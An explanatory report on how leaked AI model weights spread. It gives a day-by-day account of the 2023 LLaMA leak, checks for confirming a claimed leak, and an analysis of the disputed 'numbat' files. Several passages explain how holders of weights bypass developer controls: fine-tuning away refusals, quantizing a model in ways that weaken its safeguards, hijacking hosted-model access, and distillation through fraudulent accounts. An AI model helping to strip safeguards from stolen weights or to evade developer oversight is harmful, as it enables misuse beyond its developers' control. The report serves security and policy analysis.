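# How fast leaked AI model weights spread and become misused

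## What leaks when model weights leak, and which intervals matter

Model weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between the simple mathematical units in an AI model's network. During training, the developer feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights until the output becomes useful. The weights and a description of the network together make up the trained model, and the weights are stored as ordinary files. Anyone who obtains a copy of the files can run the model, change it and pass it on without asking the company that trained it.

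A weight leak occurs when people the developer did not approve obtain a model's weight files. This can happen without a break-in, since an approved user can pass on a copy. Theft is a narrower category, in which an intruder or insider deliberately takes the weights and may then publish them or keep them secret. In either case, responders need to know how long they have before the copies can no longer be recovered, before the holder gets the model running, and before someone is harmed.

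### What a holder of the files can do

Running a trained model, called inference, costs a tiny fraction of what training it costs, which is the main reason weights are worth stealing. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed Nevo, the director of the Meselson Center at RAND, an American research institute. He cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and said inference usually costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). These prices are two years old, and the cost per token doesn't reflect the need for hardware with enough memory to load the model.

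Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data, and it is far cheaper than training a model from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment for governments, mentions legal drafting and medical note-taking among the ordinary uses of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

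Quantization means storing each weight in fewer bits. The model then fits on smaller hardware, at some cost in quality. Its effect on the file is simple arithmetic:

file size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model's parameters are its learned numbers, nearly all of them weights, and their count is the usual measure of its size. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, it takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on a DVD.

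How long such a file takes to move depends on the line:

transfer time in seconds = 8 × file size in bytes / line rate in bits per second

The 8 converts bytes to bits. At 100 million bits per second, a common household speed, the 14-gigabyte file takes 1,120 seconds to transfer, a little under 19 minutes. The 3.5-gigabyte version takes 280 seconds. Both times are minimums, because connections seldom run at full speed and quantized files carry some data besides the weights. Transfer time grows in proportion to file size, so a model a thousand times larger than the 14-gigabyte one would take about 13 days.

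### Why the developer cannot call a copy back

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers controls every use of the model. It can filter requests, monitor accounts for abuse and close them, and correct a fault for all users at once. None of these controls apply to a copy of the weights run elsewhere. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports on a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. According to the paper, once other organisations hold the weights, safeguards that the provider runs "are no longer universally enforceable".

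*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that many of the limits on a deployed system are in the weights themselves. A copied model may therefore still refuse dangerous requests at first. But the holder can retrain it, and Nevo thought such guardrails "don't really matter" against someone with the weights. The Microsoft and NVIDIA authors add that fine-tuning, or even compression, can weaken built-in protections while leaving a model's performance on tasks intact. Someone who quantizes a model only to fit it on cheaper hardware may therefore unintentionally weaken its safeguards.

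Hosting platforms can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but removal does not affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. Their account concerns models that developers released on purpose, but the same applies to leaked weights. Closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones, and a thief faces none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain a company. The theft of a closed model could therefore bring the risks of an open release without the tests and precautions that a careful developer would have completed first.

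Leaked weight files do not include the training data or the code that produced them, and they do not improve when the developer trains a better version. There is some disagreement over whether they are enough to run the model. Nevo warned that the exact architecture (the layout of the network) cannot always be inferred from the weights, though he thought this a small obstacle compared with training a model oneself. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an undated blog post that Banerjee describes as hastily written, assumes that the weights do reveal the architecture. Much probably depends on the format, since a file that names and orders every block of numbers reveals much more than a bare list would. A thief who can reach the weights can often also reach the code stored beside them.

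### Four events that the word "stolen" covers

News reports use "leaked" and "stolen" for several different things. It helps to ask who holds the original weights afterwards.

After a public leak, anyone may have a copy of the model's weights. The best-known example is LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to approved researchers in 2023. Its weights soon spread to people Meta had not approved.

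After a secret theft, the weights are held by the thief and perhaps a few partners or buyers. The thief may be an employee. Nevo imagined a company in which 50 employees can read the weights and each has a 98% chance of not leaking them. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is nearly two-thirds. He chose the 98% for illustration, and the calculation assumes the employees act independently, but it shows how quickly small individual risks add up.

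People who use a hosted model without authorisation do not get a copy of its weights. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security firm Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, one of which contained the full working instructions of an attack program that looks for such services and uses them to plan break-ins. Attackers of this kind gain only access to the model, though Symantec's researchers call it "the stolen model". The owner can end that access by closing the service to strangers or cancelling the stolen key.

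Distillation also leaves the original weights in place. A developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the new model acquires some of the stronger one's capability. The practice is often legitimate. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) objects to distillation through fraudulent accounts, proxy networks or breaches of a company's terms of service. American agencies have accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Unlike someone who steals the weights, a developer who distills a model needs a long series of queries, which the stronger model's developer can detect and cut off, and then a training run.

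Even the word "leak" can mislead. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a badly configured publishing system at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including drafts about an unreleased model. This let people read about the model but not run it.

### The intervals

Five intervals describe what happens after someone takes a set of model weights. Three start when the weights are taken and two start at first use, so they do not form a single chain.

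| Interval | It ends when | What mostly sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Taking to detection | the developer learns that someone has the weights | whether the taker publishes them; how closely the developer watches its own systems |
| Taking to irreversible spread | no available action can remove every copy | how many people copy the file, and where they keep it |
| Taking to first use | a holder runs the model usefully | file size, hardware and skill |
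| First use to loss of safeguards | the model no longer refuses what its developer trained it to refuse | the cost and difficulty of retraining |
| First use to harm | someone suffers damage to which the model contributed | the holder's intentions, and what the model makes easier |

A public leak speeds up detection because the post is meant to be found, and the developer can find it too. Detection and irreversible spread then happen close together, so a fast takedown has at least some chance of limiting the spread. How soon each downloader first uses the model depends on their equipment, but safeguards can be lost for everyone at once, because a single downloader can retrain the model to remove them and post the result. An insider may keep the files for months before posting them. The public events then begin at the posting, but the insider's own time to first use began much earlier.

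If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights to a data centre in its own country, that single copy makes the spread irreversible, because no host there will honour a takedown and no foreign court can seize the disks. First use comes as soon as the hardware is ready, and a state can prepare the hardware before the theft. Loss of safeguards and the first harm may follow while the developer still believes its weights are safe. Detection comes early in a public leak, but here it may come last or not at all. If a criminal instead keeps the only stolen copy on a disk within reach of the police, they could still recover the weights by seizing the disk, until the criminal sends a copy to someone else.

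Banerjee thinks a state that stole a leading American model would keep quiet. Admitting the theft would harm its diplomatic relations and prompt the laboratories to tighten their security, which might prevent a second theft. Publishing the model would give the developer a way to prove the theft, for instance if it had trained the model beforehand to respond to a secret phrase. Selling public access wouldn't make much money, since the original company can run the model more cheaply. Banerjee thinks most of the value lies in private use, especially of an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. He allows that activists who believe in open models might publish a stolen one, but thinks it very unlikely. This is reasoning about motives rather than evidence of what thieves have done, but it gives responders a sensible starting assumption that silence after a suspected theft is what they would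 see if a state had taken the model, so it isn't a reason for relief.

Other kinds of espionage show how long an intrusion can go undetected. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, a group that analysts link to Russian foreign intelligence hid a backdoor in software updates that 18,000 organisations downloaded, then installed further malicious software in more than 200 of them. Nevo quoted an estimate that the intruders had about 14 months of undetected access. We can't infer the typical delay at an AI company from one exceptional case that involved no model weights, but it shows that detection can take more than a year, far longer than the minutes or days needed to transfer a file.

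Bengio and colleagues put the lead of the best closed models over the best open-weight ones at less than a year. If that still holds, a theft that goes unnoticed for 14 months may come to light when models of similar ability are already free to download. The marginal risk, meaning the harm the theft adds beyond what people could already do with other tools, would by then have shrunk. Nevo accepts something like this for economic competition between countries. He rejects it for catastrophic misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its maker has released a better one. A thief who used the model in the first month would also have benefited before open-weight models caught up.

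### How little the record holds

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft as of December 2025, but they do not take this as proof of good defences. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Research suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years.

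A theft enters that count only if the developer notices it, confirms it, and lets the public know. A competent secret theft is left out because the developer doesn't notice it.

In 2026, American legislators asked AI companies for better information about attempts to steal their models and their defences against them. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) announced letters to nine companies on 30 April. Among other things, the letters asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had policies for telling the government about threats. In July, former officials warned the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee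 on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in letters dated 30 September. He asked for an account of their defences and for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights. In his view, the theft of one advanced model could wipe out the American lead over China.

In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters story on Khanna's letters, Alper wrote that there were few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights. The safety report counted none, and Reuters may differ because it used a looser standard of proof or counted leaks as thefts. The companies had not immediately answered requests for comment.

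Two items from November 2026 add little. On the 20th, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models. The report attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities "extracted from American models", but none of its five headline findings mentions stolen weights. Since the report has a classified annex, this omission is weak evidence about what the government knows. Earlier that month, burner22, an anonymous account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, claimed in *numbat* to hold an unfinished Anthropic model, but the claim is unverified.

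The LLaMA leak is consistent with the safety report's statement of "no confirmed theft". Bengio and colleagues list theft and leakage as separate ways closed weights can get out, and their statement covers only theft. Meta had chosen to send the files to outsiders, so anyone who had them could pass on a copy without breaking in. The leak also happened in public, so its early stages can be dated, unlike those of a secret theft.

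## The LLaMA leak of 2023, day by day

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI), a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (7B, 13B, 33B and 65B). In *Introducing LLaMA*, published that day, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted a passage from Meta's paper that explains much of what followed. According to the passage, the 13B model beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks at a tenth of the size, and could run on a single GPU (a graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI computing).

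Meta published the code for running the models but withheld the weights. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, people had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case which academics, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories to approve. Approved applicants received a download link and agreed to use the models non-commercially.

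People outside Meta had probably had the weights for only a day or so when they leaked. Applicants were still asking one another on 1 March whether Meta had approved anyone, and the first complaints about failed downloads appeared in the early hours of 2 March.

### How the files got out

The files leaked as a torrent, which people download from one another, so there was no central host to shut down. Most accounts, including CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* and The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, date the torrent to Friday 3 March. But Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that a user called llamanon posted it on 4chan, an anonymous message board, at about 9:45 pm Indian time (16:15 UTC) on Thursday 2 March.

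A timestamp on GitHub, where Meta had published its code, supports the earlier date. At 23:05 UTC on 2 March, someone filed a pull request (a proposed edit that a project's owner can accept or refuse) to add the torrent link to LLaMA's own page, so the torrent must have existed by then. The elapsed days given here therefore run from 2 March. Counts from the press date would be one day lower.

The pull request came just under seven hours after the 4chan post. Its stated purpose was to save Meta bandwidth, and it included the link to Meta's application form, which Analytics India Magazine took as a dig at the approval process. Because of the pull request, anyone at Meta who looked at the project's page that evening could have learned of the leak.

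The torrent worked badly at first. On 3 March one user complained that nobody was supplying the file. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, found that his download would take more than 16 hours. The best account of what happened next is the transcript he later published of his 6 March interview with The Verge.

Presser looked through the pieces of the torrent that had already arrived and found a working download link. Meta had sent the link to the leaker, who had accidentally included it in the torrent. Presser used it to download the files from Meta's servers at up to 220 megabytes a second and was experimenting with the model about half an hour later. He then told the public about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours, at around 2 am his time.

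Presser had his own copy by then. He uploaded it to a storage service that charges nothing for downloads, and within 90 minutes he had changed his download script to fetch the files from there. By 6 March his announcement had more than 140,000 views. He assumed thousands of people had downloaded the model, but he had no count.

The dates in Presser's notes suggest that Meta cancelled the leaker's link on the night of 4 to 5 March. If so, the link kept working for more than two and a half days after the torrent appeared. Meta could have cancelled it at any time, and did so soon after Presser drew wide attention to it.

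Posting as shawwn, in *llama-dl*, the page where he shared the script, Presser recorded the size of the full set as 235,164,838,073 bytes. The four models have about 118 billion parameters between them, so at 2 bytes per parameter they should take up 236 gigabytes, which agrees well. Download times varied with the source:

| Source of the full set | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own link | about 120 megabytes a second | 33 minutes |
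| Presser's copy, to a server in Chicago | 40 megabytes a second | 98 minutes |
| The torrent, as of 4 March | about 11 megabytes a second | about 6 hours |

An earlier version of the *llama-dl* page (shawwn, 2023) gives the speed for Meta's link, and dividing the download size by that speed gives the 33 minutes. Few people needed the full set, since the 7B model alone takes up only about 14 gigabytes.

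The files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared them with the version Meta distributed and that they matched. The leaker had also exposed a link, and Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker by checking it against its list of links it had sent out.

### From data-centre chips to a Raspberry Pi

Some approved users had the smallest model working before it leaked. About an hour before the 4chan post, one of them reported sensible output from the 7B model on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Approved users were discussing their problems in public, so people who got the files without permission could read the solutions.

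On 4 March, two days after the posting, a user named David Rose wrote that he had finished downloading the torrent and loaded the 7B model in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduced his post. The weights take up 14 of those gigabytes, and the rest is mostly working space for the text being processed. Others may have loaded the model earlier without reporting it, so the first use came at most two days after the posting.

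Over the same weekend, people ran the 7B model on cheaper hardware. Analytics India Magazine mentions one version running on an RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card, and another on a desktop CPU, where it produced several words a second.

Presser said that running a model the size of LLaMA 65B, the largest version, usually took eight A100s, which are data-centre GPUs made by Nvidia. By the morning of 5 March he was quoting someone who ran it on one A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, rented for $1.50 an hour. That user had quantized the weights to 8 bits each, so they took up 65 gigabytes and fitted on the card. Renting meant that people could run the model without owning the hardware. Most people did not own it, as Stella Biderman, director of the research group EleutherAI, pointed out in The Verge three days later.

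For several days the common view on Twitter was that LLaMA was poor, but the first samples understated what the leaked model could do. Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's example code, which did nothing to stop the model from repeating itself. He corrected them and found the results close to those of GPT-3. He pointed users of his page to the improved settings on 7 March, five days after the posting.

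By 9 March there were instructions for running a smaller, 4-bit version of the model on graphics cards with only 6 gigabytes of memory, according to *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* (cedrickchee, 2023). Between 9 and 11 March, separate torrents appeared for these converted weights, which Meta had not made.

On 10 March, eight days after the posting, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary processor with no graphics card. People could now use the model on laptops they already owned. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Willison ran the 13B model on a MacBook Pro with 64 gigabytes of memory. By 13 March the technology press had reported LLaMA running on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer about the size of a bank card.

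Many of the later dates come from one leaked internal Google memo on open language models, whose chronology Manson reproduces in *LLaMA Timeline*. The memo's author credits Artem Andreenko with the Raspberry Pi version and dates it to 12 March. This version was too slow to be practical because the computer had to keep moving weights in and out of its small memory.

The memo is useful, but dates that rest on it alone could be off by a week or more. It dates Gerganov's work to 18 March, eight days after the release, and describes it as the first version fast enough to use without a GPU. The memo may be referring to a later, faster version, but someone had already got several words a second from a desktop processor two weeks earlier.

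### Turning the leaked model into a chatbot

The leaked LLaMA was a base model, which Meta had trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. It might respond to a question with an answer or with more questions. On 6 March Presser predicted that a clever research group would turn it into something like ChatGPT within about a year, or two at most.

A week later, according to the memo, researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. Presser, however, had been thinking of a more elaborate method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training. The memo dates an open model and dataset of that kind, from a project called Open Assistant, to 15 April, 40 days after Presser spoke. His shorter estimate was about nine times too long, even though he knew the model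 well and was eager for this to happen.

According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Stanford held back Alpaca's trained weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. This had little effect, because a programmer named Eric Wang published code that could do the same kind of training in hours on one RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card. His method, low-rank fine-tuning, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers to use with them. People could therefore share their improvements as small separate files without passing on anything of Meta's. The engineer who wrote the memo thought this put the improvements outside Meta's licence, but that is not a legal ruling.

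More chatbots followed, and the memo is the only source here for their dates and costs. Vicuna, a 13B model from a group of universities, was released on 19 March and cost $300 to train. GPT4All, from the company Nomic, followed on 25 March and cost $100. A method called LLaMA-Adapter, dated 28 March, needed one hour of training and adjusted only 1.2 million parameters. Koala, from Berkeley, came out on 3 April and also cost $100. All these projects were cheap because Meta had already paid to train LLaMA itself, which was the expensive part.

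Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online, so its ability came from OpenAI's model as well as Meta's. This is a form of distillation, and it shows that developers can combine leaked weights with published output from a rival's model.

The quality of these chatbots is harder to establish. Vicuna's developers claimed near-parity with Google's Bard, but they had used GPT-4 as the judge, a method that the memo's author called suspect. Koala's developers asked people to compare its answers with ChatGPT's. The raters preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time, but they chose ChatGPT slightly more often than Koala. The results still suggest that within about a month hobbyists had chatbots that felt like ChatGPT in casual conversation.

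Some of what people built on LLaMA that spring didn't use leaked copies. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer who used 4chan, turned the 13B model into a chatbot on Discord, a chat service, and users got it to produce hate speech. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that he said he had downloaded the model legitimately. Because approved and unapproved copies were circulating at the same time, observers often couldn't tell which kind someone had used.

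By late March hobbyists also had alternatives. On 28 March the chip company Cerebras released a set of models it had trained from scratch, and the memo's author concluded that the community no longer depended on LLaMA. Even if every copy of LLaMA had been recalled after that date, people would still have had other models to build on, though perhaps not equally good ones.

### Meta's response

Meta did not deny the leak when Vice asked about it. A spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. The company would not tell The Verge whether the files were authentic or where they had come from. *Llama drama as Meta's mega language model leaks* reports that Meta continued to share LLaMA with selected researchers.

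On 6 March, four days after the posting, Meta tried to remove copies by sending takedown demands to Hugging Face. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero, a Hugging Face staff member, announced one of the demands on the page it concerned and invited Meta and the page's owner to discuss it publicly. Someone replied that the linked discussion was already dead. Vice attributed an almost identical notice to GitHub, probably by mistake, and found the repository offline. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights.

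Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, 18 days after the posting, targeted Presser's llama-dl page on GitHub. Meta's agent stated that most of the copies other users had made of the page infringed equally, and on 21 March GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, disabling them. The weights themselves stayed online because llama-dl offered a short script that fetched them from somewhere else.

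The weights remained easy to find. On 25 March, four days after GitHub acted, Graves (2023), in *LLaMA.cpp*, proposed adding Gerganov's program to a free software collection and said the weights were available by torrent. Neko-Institute-of-Science, in *LLaMA-7B-HF*, offered a converted copy of the 7B model on Hugging Face, with a link to a torrent of all the sizes. The torrent's name includes the date 4-04-23, four weeks after Meta's first demands to Hugging Face. Takedowns made the model less convenient to get from well-known hosts for a while, but they can't remove copies shared by torrent.

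Congress took even longer to respond. The Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on 6 June, 96 days after the posting. Its leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, acknowledged that open models had benefits for research and competition. But they complained that Meta had released this one with "seemingly minimal protections" when it should have expected the weights to spread. They asked Meta to explain by 15 June how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, what it had done to stop copies getting out, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on its own servers instead.

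The senators also compared LLaMA with ChatGPT. When asked to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needs money to get out of trouble, ChatGPT refused, but LLaMA wrote it. They mentioned that Stanford had taken Alpaca's chatbot offline soon after its release because it gave false and troubling answers. However, the method for making another Alpaca remained public.

Six weeks after the letter, Meta released the weights of Llama 2 under a licence that allowed many commercial uses, so most people no longer had much reason to look for the leaked version.

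| Date in 2023 | Days since posting | Event | Date from the Google memo only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | −6 | Meta announces LLaMA and invites applications for the weights | No |
| 2 March | 0 | Torrent appears on 4chan; someone proposes adding the link to Meta's GitHub page | No |
| 4 March | 2 | A torrent user reports running the 7B model | No |
| 5 March (probable) | 3 | Meta shuts off the leaker's download link; Presser's copy replaces it | No |
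| 5 March | 3 | Presser quotes a user running the 65B model on one rented GPU | No |
| 6 March | 4 | Meta sends takedown demands to Hugging Face | No |
| 9 March | 7 | Instructions appear for a 4-bit version on 6-gigabyte cards | No |
| 10 March | 8 | Gerganov releases llama.cpp | No (the memo has 18 March) |
| 12 March | 10 | LLaMA runs on a Raspberry Pi | Yes, though the press had the story by 13 March |
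| 13 March | 11 | Stanford releases Alpaca | Yes |
| 19 March | 17 | Vicuna | Yes |
| 20–21 March | 18–19 | Meta sends its notice to GitHub, which applies it to 403 repositories | No |
| 25 March | 23 | GPT4All | Yes |
| 28 March | 26 | LLaMA-Adapter; Cerebras releases models trained from scratch | Yes |
| 3 April | 32 | Koala | Yes |
| 15 April | 44 | Open Assistant | Yes |
| 6 June | 96 | Two senators write to Zuckerberg | No |
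| 18 July | 138 | Meta releases Llama 2 with its weights | No |

### What carries over to a closed model of 2026

The LLaMA dates are a fair guide to how fast files spread once someone posts them publicly, but a much poorer guide to how soon a thief could use a stolen frontier model. LLaMA was small, Meta had published the code to run it, many outsiders had permission to hold it, and it had no safeguards to remove. A closed frontier model of 2026 differs in all four ways, but these differences don't always slow a thief down.

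Size is a much bigger obstacle to running a leaked model than to copying it. Developers of closed models seldom disclose parameter counts, so this example assumes 1 trillion. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 2,000 gigabytes, between eight and nine times the whole LLaMA set. They would download in about 14 hours at the speed of Presser's copy. But holding them in memory would take 25 80-gigabyte cards of the kind one person used to run the 65B model in 2023. A hobbyist could not do with such a model what was done with LLaMA on the weekend of 4 March, but a state or a well-funded company might already own the machines.

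The missing inference code is probably a smaller obstacle. LLaMA's users had Meta's code to start from, but volunteers still had to write the software for ordinary computers. Someone holding stolen weights today would start with mature tools. Gerganov's program is still in active development, and in November 2026 Willison wrote about a 27B model on his laptop. These tools help less the more the stolen model's design differs from those they already support.

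Meta made a leak likely by approving wide access to the weights. Any one of an unknown number of recipients could leak them, and one did, apparently within a day or so. A company that shares no weights with outsiders avoids this risk, though employees with access to the files could still leak them.

LLaMA had no trained refusals, so the time from first use to loss of safeguards was zero, and we can't learn from this case how long it takes to remove safeguards. The model also lacked instruction training, which slowed people down. They waited five days for decent settings and 11 days for a version that followed instructions. A thief who takes the finished version of a closed model gets the instruction training along with the refusals, and can skip that wait.

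LLaMA improved quickly because many people worked on it publicly, and one person's fix was available to everyone else within hours. A thief who keeps stolen weights secret can rely only on his own staff. If those weights became public, many people would work on them again, but only those with access to large machines could test anything at full size until somebody produced a smaller version.

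## Confirming a reported leak and dating the theft

It was easy to check whether the leaked LLaMA files were real because Meta had sent the originals to outsiders, and an engineer could compare the two sets. Outsiders have no originals of a closed model, so when someone anonymously posts files they say are a stolen copy, the public has to judge them from indirect evidence.

The developer can compare a few thousand numbers from the posted files with its own copy and should know within hours whether they match. If the thief has quantized the weights, the numbers will differ slightly but still follow the originals closely. The developer's access logs may also show when the weights were copied. A government, a hosting platform or a rival company has neither the originals nor the logs, and must rely on slower and weaker checks until the developer makes a statement.

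### Four checks, from minutes to weeks

The quickest check is to calculate how large the files should be and compare that with their actual size. A weight file in the usual format opens with a header that lists every block of numbers and its dimensions, so anyone can add up the parameters and multiply by the bytes per parameter. This takes minutes, needs no large download and catches careless fakes, such as a supposed trillion-parameter model in 50 gigabytes of files.

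The size of a repository doesn't prove that anyone trained or stole a large model. *vacuum-16t*, a joke model on Hugging Face, has 16.5 trillion parameters, all of them zero. Its uploader explains that the site calculates a model's parameter count from the headers and never reads the parameter values. The files have a nominal size of 8.25 terabytes, all of which counted against the uploader's storage allowance. But the upload came to only about 692 kilobytes, because every block of zeros was identical and the site needed just one copy. A second empty model, *leviathan 19t*, has a nominal size of 9.5 terabytes and took a few hundred kilobytes to upload.

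The next check is to download part of the model and examine its weights. A 10-gigabyte file downloads within minutes, and an ordinary computer can analyse it within an hour or so. Training leaves patterns in the weights. For example, a few are usually far larger than the rest, and layers differ from one another in regular ways. A file of zeros or random noise lacks these patterns, so it is immediately recognisable as fake.

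Realistic patterns are weaker evidence, because a forger can slightly alter the weights of a published open model and post them under a new name. Analysts also need to compare the files with known open models and to sample several files, since a forger could put one realistic file in front of hundreds of worthless ones. Heavy quantization makes the patterns harder to detect because, at 4 bits, each stored number can take only 16 values.

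Outsiders get their best evidence by running the model. Testers give the same prompts to the suspected copy and the developer's hosted model, then compare the answers. This takes an afternoon for a small model. A model of several terabytes takes most of a day to download over a fast line and needs a cluster of expensive machines to load. A genuine copy may still do badly because of quantization or poor settings, as LLaMA's first users found, and a fake may give similar answers because its maker distilled the real model. If the developer hasn't released the model, outsiders have no hosted version to compare with the copy.

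Sometimes a seller offers a chat window to a "leaked" model but no files. The seller may not have a copy of the model, because they can forward each question to the real service through someone else's account. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes Google's findings on "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models. Some groups break in and then pass the access to others, who resell it.

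The developer's own statement can settle whether a reported leak is real, but it may take hours or weeks to appear, and some developers never make one. Meta would not tell reporters whether the LLaMA files were authentic, but its takedown demands suggested they were, since a company seldom claims copyright in files it doesn't recognise. An early denial may cover only what investigators have found so far.

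| Check | Time for a model of several terabytes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| File count and size | Minutes | Empty or invented files can have the right size |
| Statistics of the weights | An hour or so for a sample | Altered weights from an open model look trained |
| Behaviour against the hosted model | Days, with a large cluster | Distillation can make a fake sound right; poor settings can make a real copy look bad |
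| Developer's statement | Hours to weeks, or never | Silence has many causes; early statements may be incomplete |

### Numbat

Around 1 November 2026, the anonymous Hugging Face user burner22 posted files under the name "numbat" and described them as a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of Anthropic's next Mythos-class model. None of burner22's claims about the files have been verified, and critics have said the model is probably fake. According to burner22, the model has about 14 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each in 772 files that total 7.72 terabytes. The files are supposedly a compressed copy made for Anthropic's evaluation team. burner22 declined to say how the files leaked.

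The claimed size is consistent with the claimed number of parameters. The files supposedly use NVFP4, an Nvidia format that stores 4 bits for each weight plus an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight in all. At that rate, 7.72 terabytes would hold 13.7 trillion weights.

Hugging Face displays only 6.8 trillion parameters for the same files, but this mismatch is weak evidence either way on whether they are fake, because it has a likely innocent explanation. The numbers in the empty *vacuum-16t* are labeled as 4-bit, so the site counted two of them per byte. The numbers in Numbat's files are labeled as 8-bit. If each 8-bit number holds a pair of 4-bit weights, the site would count each pair as one parameter, and the files would contain 13.6 trillion weights. An unfinished upload would also lower the count, and burner22 told visitors that files were still uploading.

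burner22 gave four reasons to believe the claim, but a forger could have supplied all of them:

- The codename "numbat" appeared in the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. But Anthropic had accidentally made that code public in March, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported, so anyone could have borrowed the name.
- The architecture is what people would expect of such a model. A well-informed forger would have made sure of that.
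- The compressed numbers decode without errors. They would also do so if someone had run random numbers through standard compression software.
- The file sizes and indexes agree with one another. A program that generates fake files would produce matching indexes too.

The repository also includes a training log and test results, which are text files that anyone could write.

Some details count against the claim. burner22 says the copy dates from the middle of pre-training (the long first stage of training), but puts it at step 1,830,000 of about 1.96 million, or 93% of the way through, and elsewhere describes it as the output of completed pre-training. burner22 also quotes a source-code comment that refers to the launch of numbat. If Anthropic's programmers were preparing for a launch in March, it would be odd for the model still to be in pre-training in November. Finally, burner22 says that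 Anthropic compressed the weights into Nvidia's format to test them on Amazon's Trainium2 chips. This is possible because software can convert between formats, but it is an unusual choice.

Numbat has no known public resolution. The closest thing to one is a 30 November statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that he postponed pre-training of the company's next generation of models from November to January, partly to protect its weights better, and said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. This denial is weak evidence against a theft, since he was explaining a delay and the report doesn't mention Numbat. The schedule casts slightly more doubt on burner22's claim. If pre-training of the next generation had not begun, a checkpoint that was 93% complete on 1 November must have come from another run, which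 Anthropic may well have had.

Numbat is probably a fake, mainly because everything offered as proof was either already public or easy to invent. An outsider would learn more from spending an hour on the statistics of a few files than from further argument about the parameter count. Anthropic could settle the question even faster by checking whether it ever saved a checkpoint at that step and whether the numbers match.

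Running the model to check whether the leak is real would be difficult and risky. The weights alone would fill the memory of 97 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes each. The repository also supplies its own loading program, so a tester who used it would be running code from an anonymous source.

The page showed 5,846 downloads, but that doesn't measure how many people have the model. Even the empty *vacuum-16t* had 827 downloads. If every Numbat download had been complete, Hugging Face would have sent about 45,000 terabytes, so many visitors probably fetched only the small descriptive files.

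### Finding out what the intruders have

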